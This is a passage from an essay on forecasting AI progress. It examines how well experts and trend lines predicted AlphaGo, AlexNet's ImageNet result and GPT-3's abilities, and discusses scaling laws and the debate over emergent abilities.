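| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | World-champion level within ten years | By 2017 | Search speed of future chips |
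| 2008 | Bob Hearn | Equal to an 8-dan professional in 32 years | 2040 | Hardware growth alone |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | Better than any human in four years | 2015 | Trend in playing strength |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | A win without handicap in "maybe ten years" | 2024 | Judgement of a leading programmer |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling | Better than any human in five years at most | By 2020 | Judgement of a games researcher |

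The forecasters had different targets, but AlphaGo reached all of them within 20 months, so the differences matter less than usual. According to computer-go.info, a website that lists games between people and programs, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, Lee Sedol in March 2016, and Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. Yamashita was a year or two early, Hsu and Bowling were right, and Coulom was seven to nine years late. The betting odds also did well. They gave a 60% chance of success by 2020, which implies even odds by 2014 if the chance was the same every year, or a few years later if it rose over time.

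Hsu got the date right, but his reasoning was wrong. He proposed to search Go the way Deep Blue searched chess. He expected a new chip to be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, several hundred chips together to multiply that speed by 100, and ten years of progress in chip-making to multiply it by 100 again. His gut feeling was that a trillion positions a second, about 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, would be enough. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue and relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which Hsu had said would not play a significant role. A forecaster who gives him full credit for the date would be trusting reasoning that led him to expect the wrong kind of machine.

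A bet from the same period shows how much an outcome can depend on the deadline. In 1997 John Tromp, a researcher and good amateur Go player, bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won the match 4–0 in the last days of December 2010. In January 2012 he played again, against a program called Zen, and lost 3–1.

### Hearn's projection from hardware

On 7 August 2008, the program MoGo beat Myungwan Kim, an 8-dan professional, with a nine-stone handicap. According to Hearn's report in Boylston Chess Club's *Computer beats pro at US Go Congress* (2008), MoGo ran on an 800-core supercomputer, and most of the audience had expected a one-sided game.

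Hearn described his calculation in a message to a mailing list for Go programmers. One of MoGo's authors had said that doubling the computing power let the program win 63% of games against its old self. Hearn took that as half a stone, so a full stone needed two doublings, or about four years if computing power doubles every two years. Kim thought that he would have had a hard game at eight stones. The time needed to reach Kim's level was therefore

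8 stones × 2 doublings per stone × 2 years per doubling = 32 years.

The rounding overstated the value of a doubling. On the Elo scale, a 63% score corresponds to a gap of about 92 points, and one rank is about 230 points. A doubling is therefore worth 0.4 of a stone, which changes the answer to 40 years.

Hearn acknowledged that 32 years might be too short an estimate, because a program may gain more against a weaker copy of itself than against other opponents, and the gains might not continue. But the estimate also assumed no improvement in the software, and he thought better software might shorten it by a decade. He found even the reduced figure surprisingly long, since his intuition was about ten years.

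Software improvements mattered much more than Hearn's formula implied. In March 2012 Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, with a handicap of only four stones, running on four ordinary computers with 22 cores in total. The handicap had fallen by five stones in less than four years, on a far smaller machine. Hearn's formula allowed for a drop of less than one stone over that period, on a machine as large as the earlier one.

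A longer record would have helped Hearn. Grace found in 2013 that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and attributed around half of this to hardware, twice what Hearn assumed. At one stone a year, programs would have made up Kim's eight stones by 2016. But Hearn had a reason to distrust the long-run average, if he knew it. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors had done little for Go programs, because their methods couldn't use the extra speed. Monte Carlo tree search ended that period in 2006, so Hearn had only two years of data under the new method to extrapolate from.

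### Projections from ratings

The Go program Zen played on KGS, an internet server that ranks people and programs together. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (Ball, 2012) lists Zen's rank as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012.

To project a date from this, a forecaster has to place the best professionals on the amateur scale. Nick Wedd, who maintains computer-go.info, explains his conversion in the site's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. He counts a 1-dan professional as 6⅓ dan amateur and each further professional grade as a third of a stone, so a 9-dan professional is 9 dan amateur. Zen was four ranks below that in 2012. It would draw level in 2016 at the long-run rate of one stone a year, or in 2015 at its own rate since 2009 of four ranks in three years.

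Progress then slowed. When DeepMind tested Zen and Crazy Stone in 2015, the highest KGS rank of each was 6 dan, one rank above Zen's in 2012. Results against top professionals improved even less. Crazy Stone beat one 9-dan professional in 2013 and another in 2014 with a four-stone handicap, but Zen lost with the same handicap in both years. In March 2015 Crazy Stone played with three stones and lost. A forecaster who used only the years since 2012 would have projected a gain of a third of a rank a year and expected a program to match the best professionals in 2024. Coulom's guess of "maybe ten years" agrees with that projection, so it was a fair reading of the recent data.

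The method of converting professional ranks to the dan scale used for programs can change the projected date as much as the assumed rate of improvement does. Silver and colleagues put Crazy Stone at 1,929 on their Elo scale and Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, at 2,908. At 230 points a rank, Fan Hui is about 4.3 ranks above Crazy Stone's 6 dan, or roughly 10.3 dan. Wedd's conversion puts him at 6⅔ dan. Wedd places a top professional seven grades above a 2-dan professional, with each grade worth a third of a stone. Adding those grades to the Elo-based figure puts a top professional at about 12.6 dan instead of 9.

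| Assumed progress | If top professionals are 9 dan | If they are 12.6 dan |
|---|---|---|
| One rank a year from 5 dan in 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
| One rank a year from 6 dan in 2015 | 2018 | 2022 |
| A third of a rank a year from 6 dan in 2015 | 2024 | 2035 |

Handicap games support the lower conversion. If a 6-dan program and a 9-dan professional are about evenly matched at four stones, the professional is 9 or 10 dan on the program's scale. The Elo figures probably give a higher answer because a stone is worth more Elo points between strong players, who make fewer mistakes to cancel it out. Wedd's conversion assumes that a stone is worth the same at every level. He also warns that his data mix several national rating systems and hardware ranging from two-core laptops to AlphaGo's cluster.

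In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs were improving by about one dan a year and might therefore beat the world champion in about a decade. This implicitly assumes that the champion was about ten ranks ahead, but handicap games suggested a gap of three or four. He may have counted each professional grade as a full rank.

### AlphaGo's measured strength

DeepMind built AlphaGo around two neural networks. The policy network proposes moves. It learned from about 30 million positions in human games until it could predict the next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best network from any other group. A copy then trained by playing against earlier versions of itself, and eventually won more than 80% of games against the original. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When the team trained it on complete games, it memorised their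 outcomes and did poorly on new positions, so they generated 30 million self-play games and trained it on one position from each.

During a game, the program repeatedly follows a line of play into the future. At each step it chooses the move with the highest sum of two numbers: the average result of that move so far, and a bonus proportional to

P / (1 + N),

where P is the probability that the policy network gave the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The bonus sends the search towards moves that look natural, and shrinks as it learns how they turn out. At the end of each line, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game. When its time is up, it plays the move it has visited most.

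Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games (99.8%) against other Go programs. It still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when it gave that program a four-stone handicap. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on many machines and won 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

Silver and colleagues also ran the same software on different amounts of hardware. The last column below divides each version's lead over Crazy Stone by 230 points. Crazy Stone used 32 processors and no graphics chips (GPUs).

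| Version of AlphaGo | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating | Ranks above Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, one GPU | 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 1.1 |
| One machine, two GPUs | 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 3.5 |
| One machine, eight GPUs | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 4.2 |
| Cluster used against Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 5.3 |
| Largest cluster | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 5.4 |

More hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating by almost 1,000 points, from amateur to professional strength. Fan Hui, the professional it beat 5–0, was rated 2,908, which is within that range. On a single machine, AlphaGo would have been about even with him and very unlikely to win all five games, so it probably needed the cluster for that result.

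These ratings can also be used to roughly measure the discontinuity. If Go programs improve by one rank a year, the version that beat Fan Hui was about five years ahead of the best earlier program. If they improve by a third of a rank a year, it was about 16 years ahead. The single-machine version was four years ahead at the faster rate and 12½ years ahead at the slower one.

### Was it a decade ahead of trend?

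On the day of the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that the result was "at least one decade faster than trend", citing DeepMind's paper. But the paper describes what people had believed, not a trend. It cites three works, from 2000, 2002 and 2014, for the belief that such a win was at least a decade away. A forecast of a decade or more made in 2000 or 2002 fits a win in 2015 quite well. The 2014 work is the Wired article containing Coulom's guess.

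Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts on the question. He and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic before anyone outside DeepMind knew of AlphaGo. He had also heard that game-AI experts at a gathering about a year before his post generally agreed that a serious effort by a company like Google could speed up progress. He thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, and that the gap might shrink or disappear after allowing for hardware, data, team size and the neural-network programs that came just before it.

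His point about hardware is the most striking but also the weakest. The version with one GPU was barely stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, but its forty search threads were sharing that single GPU, and adding a second one recovered 557 of the 987 Elo points between the smallest and largest versions. Any serious hobbyist could get a machine with two GPUs, although one with 48 processors was less common. Facebook's program, darkforest, used up to 64 GPUs, eight times as many as AlphaGo on one machine, and reached only 5 dan. Hardware did matter for training, since DeepMind trained its networks on 50 GPUs for about a month, and independent programmers had nothing similar.

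The case for counting the earlier neural networks is better. Programmers began trying them in Go in late 2014, and four members of the AlphaGo team presented one at a conference in 2015. Darkforest gained two or three ranks within months, and in January 2016 an experimental Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range, reportedly because its author had added a neural network. In May 2014 an outsider named Alex Lamb, commenting on a blog post about the Wired article, had asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) on Go, though he didn't expect it to match the best programs.

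DeepMind's own tests suggest that roughly half of AlphaGo's lead on a single machine came from an approach that others were already taking, and half from the value network, a component that had seemed out of reach. A version with the policy network and simulated games, but no value network, had a rating of 2,416, about two ranks above Crazy Stone. That version was close to what rival teams were trying to build. The value network added another two ranks.

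The adjustment for effort is harder to judge. Fifteen to twenty people worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on darkforest, and a larger team should make faster progress. A forecaster in 2014 who didn't know about the AlphaGo team could only have estimated the probability of such an effort. If she thought there was a 40% chance that a large company would take up Go within two years, and a 50% chance that it would then succeed by 2016, she should have given a win by then at least a 20% chance, even if her trend line pointed to 2024. Forecasters who don't make such an estimate beforehand can use effort to excuse any missed forecast, as Herbert Simon did in chess.

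The progress of other programs after AlphaGo counts against the idea that Google had merely outspent everyone. In March 2016 Zen still needed a three-stone handicap to beat a 9-dan professional. Later that year, running on a server with 44 processor cores and four GPUs, it won one of three even games against the 9-dan Cho Chikun. In July 2017 it beat another 9-dan, Chou Chun-Hsun, in two even games. A gain of three stones in under two years is much faster than the rate from 2012 to 2015, and Zen's programmers had neither DeepMind's staff nor its computing cluster.

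AlphaGo was probably four or five years ahead of the long-run trend. Yudkowsky's estimate of a decade is right only when compared with the slow progress after 2012, a period that was short and coarsely measured. Even four or five years is a large error for anyone who had to plan around the date.

### AlphaGo and AI in general

Yudkowsky was more interested in what the win implied about intelligence. He regarded AlphaGo as a sign that advanced AI was near, though he had not thought the same of Deep Blue. He argued that chess-style search fails at Go, and that people play it by intuition, using the same general-purpose brain they use for everything else. If a neural network could acquire that intuition, and similar networks could learn dozens of Atari games, then perhaps human intelligence was not so complicated and current methods already included some of its foundations. He said he had privately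 named a jump of this kind as a warning sign before it happened. That would make it better evidence than an interpretation invented afterwards, but outsiders could not check his claim. He also publicly named a possible next sign, a similar jump in machine programming.

Brundage agreed that DeepMind's methods were fairly general, but only as a way of building narrow systems. They could produce a Go program or an Atari program, but each program had to learn its own task, and nobody had yet shown comparable success at transferring skills between tasks. He also thought AlphaGo would be more impressive if it could learn without human games, which DeepMind was planning to try.

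In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It started from random play and learned only by playing itself. It beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Grace (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that it also won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. These results ruled out one of Brundage's adjustments, because the human games had evidently not been necessary.

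AlphaGo Zero also revived an old argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In 2008 they had debated whether a single AI project could improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought a few insights into how to design a mind could be enough. Hanson expected progress to come from many tools and pieces of knowledge, built up by many groups that would trade with one another. According to Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky was already saying by 2016 that progress in Go had confirmed his own view.

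In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero strengthened his case. Its design was simpler than its predecessor's, it had passed centuries of human knowledge of Go in days, and DeepMind had not assembled it from parts made by other companies. Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists and fit statistical models far better than anyone can by hand, yet these tools together had not produced general intelligence. He agreed that AlphaGo Zero was an impressive new tool but doubted that it was close to the last one needed. He said that most real software solves problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and that most of the work goes into those combinations.

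Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against it, because events had been more extreme than his own view. The result is still evidence for his view over Hanson's. If his view gave such a result a 10% chance and Hanson's gave it 4% (invented figures), both men should have been surprised, but the likelihood ratio would still be 2.5 in Yudkowsky's favour. However, his failure to predict the result makes any such figures suspect, since nobody wrote them down before the match. Yudkowsky had already misjudged one implication of the games. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), he drew conclusions about superhuman play after Lee's second loss, then added a note that AlphaGo's defeat in the fourth game had at least partly invalidated them.

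Hanson's reply also points out limits to what Go could test. The rules are exact, the program can simulate any position perfectly, and every game ends with a clear winner, so AlphaGo Zero could produce as much training data as it had time to play. Few jobs are like that. The result is good evidence that learning can replace human expertise where those conditions hold, and a forecaster should have raised her estimates for such problems a lot. But the two views on whether one system could soon do most of what people do led to nearly the same prediction about a board game, so a ratio of 2.5 is probably too generous for that question.

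## ImageNet in 2012 and a trend only two years long

Chess programs had decades of ratings before Deep Blue, and Go programs had several years of ranks before AlphaGo. The main contest in image recognition had run only twice before AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won it in October 2012.

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li, a professor at Stanford, and her students completed in 2009. An annual contest began in 2010, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) sets out the rules and lists every team's score. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled images, and the organisers tested them on at least 100,000 others. Programs named five categories for each test image, because a photograph often shows several things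 but has only one label. The top-5 error is the percentage of images for which none of the five matched the label. Guessing at random gives an error of 99.5%.

The winning entry's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, and the runner-up's, from the University of Tokyo, was 26.2%. AlexNet's makers also entered a version trained on extra ImageNet pictures, which had an error rate of 15.3%. They compared 15.3% with the runner-up's 26.2% in their paper's abstract, but 16.4% is the fairer figure. Luck with the test images can't explain the gap, since the 99.9% confidence intervals are 16.0–16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7–26.7% for the runner-up.

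Earlier winners had described each image using features that researchers designed by hand, such as the directions of edges in small patches. Their programs learned only how to sort these descriptions into categories. AlexNet also learned the features, starting from raw pixels. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small learned filters across the whole image, and it had 60 million adjustable weights. Its makers, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that training took five to six days on two graphics chips. Hsu (2025) writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that the computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house.

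### Three, four or six years early

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies the group's usual formula to these scores. The error fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years. It took one year, so AlexNet was about three years early.

AI Impacts doubted that error rates fall in a straight line, because going from 50% to 49% should be easier than going from 2% to 1%. It therefore also tried the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate. If the logarithm falls in a straight line, programs eliminate the same percentage of their mistakes each year. The reciprocal is the number of images a program labels for each mistake, and a straight line means it grows by the same amount each year.

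| Scale | Change, 2010–11 | Change, 2011–12 | Second change ÷ first | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of error (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Images per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The contest's categories also changed, which could have distorted the comparison. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, and another 90 with dog breeds in 2012. But Krizhevsky and his colleagues ran a single network on the 2010 test, where its error rate was 17.0%. The best published result on that test had been 25.7%, from 2011. If each of these results came a year after the last, AlexNet was about 2½, 3½ or 5 years early. The same design had an error rate of 18.2% on the 2012 test, so the dog categories probably made the contest slightly harder.

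### Why two points are not a trend

AI Impacts found no ten-year discontinuity in either chess or ImageNet, but the ImageNet finding is much weaker because, on the raw scale, AlexNet could not have produced one. Even a program that made no mistakes would have been only 9.8 years ahead of the trend.

The other two scales allow larger discontinuities, but the data can't show which scale is right, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly, whether the graph plots the errors, their logarithms or their reciprocals. With three or four earlier contests, a forecaster could have seen which graph was closest to straight. AI Impacts itself called the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

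The one yearly gain before AlexNet also depended on a single team. Only four teams entered in 2011. If the winner, from Xerox's European research centre, had not entered, the lowest error rate would have been 31.0%, worse than the year before. The past rate of progress would then have been negative and the formula meaningless. Even with Xerox in the contest, AlexNet would have been 11 years early on the raw scale if the team's error had been 1.5 points higher, and one year early if it had been 1.5 points lower.

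The narrow confidence intervals don't show how much progress usually varies from year to year. The forecaster needed a longer record for that, and an older contest, PASCAL VOC, had one. It had tested image recognition since 2005, with only 20 categories. In its best-known task, detection, a program has to find every object in a picture and draw a box around it. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) report in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that progress in detection was slow from 2010 to 2012, with small gains from combining existing methods. Entries to the 2012 ImageNet contest also suggest slow progress, since no team but AlexNet's matched the previous year's winning score. This makes AlexNet look more like a break from the trend than the figure of three years does, though the evidence comes from a different task and a slightly harder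 test.

### The contests that neural networks had already won

AlexNet was less surprising to anyone who had been following neural networks. Dan Cireşan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had been training convolutional networks on graphics chips since at least the start of 2011. That February, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported an error rate of 19.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories. A year later, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported 11.2%, which was 39% lower than the best result by anyone else, 18.5%. AlexNet made a similar reduction of 36% on ImageNet eight months later.

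Schmidhuber's group had also won contests. *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images* lists four wins in a row: Chinese handwriting in May 2011, traffic signs in August 2011, image segmentation in March 2012, and the detection of dividing cells in September 2012. More than one laboratory was succeeding with convolutional networks. In the first stage of the traffic-sign contest, in January 2011, networks from two teams took the top places with 98.98% and 98.97% correct, according to the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*. On the same signs, the group's 2012 system had an error rate of 0.54%, about half that of people and a third that of the next best program.

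Speech recognition was changing too. Hsu writes that Hinton's students had their first successes with graphics chips there, before they turned to ImageNet. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, November 2012) summarised the work of four research groups and reported that deep networks had beaten the standard method on a variety of tests, "sometimes by a large margin". The article came out just after the ImageNet contest, but the groups already had the results it described.

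AlexNet's makers cited both of Cireşan's papers, but most computer-vision researchers gave these results little weight. Hsu attributes this to the small size of the datasets. CIFAR-10 was small, with 50,000 training images, but the Chinese handwriting data had 938,679 training images in 3,755 categories, nearly as many images as ImageNet and more categories. The main difference was that a single character in the middle of a small square is much simpler than a photograph of a street.

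Many vision researchers were also prejudiced against neural networks. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and his colleagues recall that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. They write that most researchers assumed a good system had to be carefully designed by hand.

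Even a forecaster who took the earlier contests seriously couldn't have predicted the 16.4% error rate. Cireşan's two CIFAR-10 scores, like ImageNet's two, were too few to establish a trend, and no formula converts an error rate on ten categories of tiny pictures into one on a thousand categories of large ones. But one method had recently beaten its rivals on handwriting, road signs, cells and speech, so a forecaster had good reason to expect that someone would try it on ImageNet, and to give it a reasonable chance of winning.

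### The contest after 2012

The organisers kept the same categories and test images from 2012 to 2014, so the scores from those years are directly comparable. The last row of the table shows a single network's error on ImageNet's validation images. That figure comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

| Year | Best system | Top-5 error | Points gained | Share of mistakes eliminated |
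|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 4.5% | 2.2 | 33% |

The new rate of improvement lasted for at least three years. The error rate fell by a similar proportion in each year from 2012 to 2015. In percentage points, the later gains were smaller than the 2012 gain, partly because fewer mistakes were left to remove.

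The later scores also show that the choice of scale matters more than the 2012 results suggested. In 2012 the three scales put AlexNet three, four and six years early, which is fairly close agreement. Extending the same three lines to 2015 puts ResNet about 5, 16 and 52 years early. A long-range forecast based on the 2010–11 rate would have been badly wrong on any of the three scales.

Much of the later progress came from people persuaded by AlexNet. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and 36 in 2014. Most of the 2013 teams and almost all of the 2014 teams used convolutional networks. A headline result can therefore speed up a trend by drawing in more researchers, and a forecaster should allow for this when deciding how far to extend the new rate.

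She should also have expected progress to slow down. A person who had practised on 500 images had an error rate of 5.1%, and by 2015 there was little left to gain. AI Impacts found that scores kept improving until 2020, but more slowly.

### What a forecaster could have concluded in October 2012

The forecaster should have expected errors on ImageNet itself to fall much further, and soon. Krizhevsky and his colleagues had written that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets", and their tests supported this. A network spread over two chips had an error 1.2 percentage points lower than a smaller one on a single chip. A network trained first on a larger set of ImageNet pictures had an error of 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for one without that training, though it also had an extra layer.

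The result was even more important as evidence about the method. If the Xerox team had reached 16.4% by refining its hand-designed features, the discontinuity would have been just as large, but a forecaster would have learned little about speech or any other task for which those features were useless. AlexNet's design contained very little that was specific to the 1,000 categories. It needed labelled examples and computing power, which researchers could also get for other tasks.

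Suppose she was comparing two hypotheses. The first was that deep networks would beat hand-designed features on most recognition tasks with enough labelled data, and the second was that their advantage was limited to simple images such as digits and road signs. If a win like AlexNet's had a 20% chance that year under the first and a 2% chance under the second (both figures are invented), the likelihood ratio is 10. A forecaster who had ignored the earlier contests and gave the first hypothesis a 20% chance should have raised it to 71%, and one who had followed them and already gave it 50% should have raised it to 91%.

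Girshick and colleagues recall a vigorous debate at the 2012 ImageNet workshop over how far AlexNet's classification result would carry over to object detection on PASCAL VOC. There was already some evidence that it would. AlexNet had also won that year's contest for naming an object and locating it, with an error of 34.2% against 50.0% for the runner-up, even though its method for drawing boxes was weaker than the runner-up's.

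Girshick and his colleagues settled the question in November 2013. They trained a copy of AlexNet on ImageNet, adjusted it using the much smaller PASCAL VOC dataset, and applied it to about 2,000 candidate regions in each picture. It scored 53.7% on the 2010 version of PASCAL VOC (higher is better), compared with 35.1% for a system that used the same kind of regions and hand-designed features. The same month, Zeiler and Fergus showed in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that features learned from ImageNet could beat the best earlier result on Caltech-256, another image test, with only six training pictures per category. Extrapolating from detection scores alone would not have predicted either result.

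The method took longer to succeed at object detection. In ImageNet's first detection contest, in 2013, two teams using convolutional networks scored 1.0% and 11.5%. The winner, with 22.6%, relied mainly on hand-designed features and used a network only to adjust its scores. Girshick's system later reached 31.4% on the same test. By 2015 the best score was 62.1%, reported in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). A forecaster who was right about the method in October 2012 could still have been wrong by a year or more about when it would win a particular contest.

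Her forecast for AI in general should have moved less. AlexNet had learned from 1.2 million examples, each with a single correct label, and few jobs come with data like that. It was still better evidence than Deep Blue, because similar neural networks were already improving speech recognition, while Deep Blue's chips could only play chess. If she thought such a result was 1.5 times as likely in a world where machines would do most paid work by 2040 as in one where they wouldn't, a 20% forecast of that outcome should have risen to 27%.

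## GPT-3 and the difference between predicting loss and predicting skills

The trend for language models in 2020 was far longer than the trend for ImageNet in 2012. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that the models' errors in predicting text fell smoothly as computing power grew by many orders of magnitude. In May the company presented GPT-3, whose error was almost exactly on that curve. GPT-3 still surprised many people, because nobody could tell from the curve which tasks such a model could do.

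### Loss and its power law

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If it gave that token 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave it 10%, the loss is 2.30. A model's overall loss is its average loss per token over a large body of text, and lower is better.

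Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (a network's adjustable weights). They found that loss followed a power law as they increased the size of the model, the amount of text or the computing power. For size, when there is enough text to train on, the law is

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters, not counting those that only encode the vocabulary. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion.

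The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and 1.60 for a model with 175 billion. This means the typical probability a model assigns to the correct next token rises from 10% to 20%. Anyone could have done this calculation in January 2020 without knowing that OpenAI was building a model of that size.

Under the same laws, the exponent for computing power is only 0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing. But design details such as the number of layers made little difference within a wide range, so further progress did not require a new idea.

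The formula doesn't predict what a model with a loss of 1.60 can do. Kaplan and colleagues themselves pointed out that a smooth fall in loss might hide large changes in ability, just as you can't tell from an economy's smooth growth which technologies are behind it.

### Three trends in one model

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models of nearly the same design as GPT-2. The largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. The record for model size had grown from about 100 million parameters in June 2018 to 17 billion in February 2020, or tenfold every nine months. GPT-3 raised it tenfold again in less than four months, five or six months ahead of that trend.

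GPT-3's loss was close to the forecast. The new models extended the trend in computing power by a factor of 100. The January law predicted that loss would fall by about 21% over that range, and the results departed only slightly from the curve.

The bigger news was that GPT-3 could take on new tasks without further training. Researchers had usually adapted a language model to each task by training it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put a few examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt. This is called few-shot learning, and GPT-2 had shown little of it, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size, but results on individual tasks followed very different patterns. TriviaQA, in the table below, tests general knowledge.

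| Parameters | TriviaQA | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0% | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 16.3% | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 26.5% | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1% | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3% | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6% | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 57.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 71.2% | 100% | 80.4% |

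On TriviaQA, the last doubling before GPT-3, from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, added about six percentage points. At that rate GPT-3 would have reached about 80%, so its 71% was a little below trend. In three-digit addition, the six smallest models got fewer than one sum in a hundred right, and a forecaster who had seen only their results would have expected the largest model to fail too. GPT-3 was on trend in loss, slightly behind on trivia and far ahead in arithmetic.

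Some of the jump in arithmetic comes from the choice of model sizes. Each model was two or three times as large as the one before, except for GPT-3, which was 13 times as large. A model with 40 billion parameters would probably have scored in between. Memorisation explains very little, since a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

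### Small gains on each step

A model's score can jump suddenly even when its underlying skill improves smoothly, if a task has many steps and the score counts only complete successes. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a mistake on any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes the task only 0.6% of the time, so a forecaster who tested it on 100 tasks would probably see no successes. At 80% per step, the model succeeds 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and at 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time.

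To foresee the rise in GPT-3's accuracy on sums, a forecaster would have needed to know how accurate the model was on each step, how many steps the task had, and whether mistakes on them were independent. Loss is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy on the steps because it averages over all kinds of text, and very little text consists of sums.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a graph, the score stays close to random guessing up to some model size and then climbs well above it, so nobody can predict the climb by extending the scores of small models. The paper's dozens of examples included three-digit arithmetic and MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, on which models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better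 than guessing.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced most of these jumps to the way researchers scored the answers. Their model is the ten-step calculation applied to tokens:

accuracy ≈ pᵏ,

where p is the chance of getting one token right and k is the number of tokens in the answer. If p rises smoothly with size, accuracy on long answers stays near zero and then shoots up.

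They tested this on models from the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, the improvement became smooth. When they used more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also examined the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, one that requires an exact match with the right answer and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. That figure is weaker evidence if most tasks used those metrics anyway. They ran a more direct test on Google's LaMDA, whose jumps disappeared when they scored the probabilities it gave to each option.

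Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement, and found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was already falling in models whose scores were still flat. But this did not let them predict how large a model would have to be for its scores to rise.

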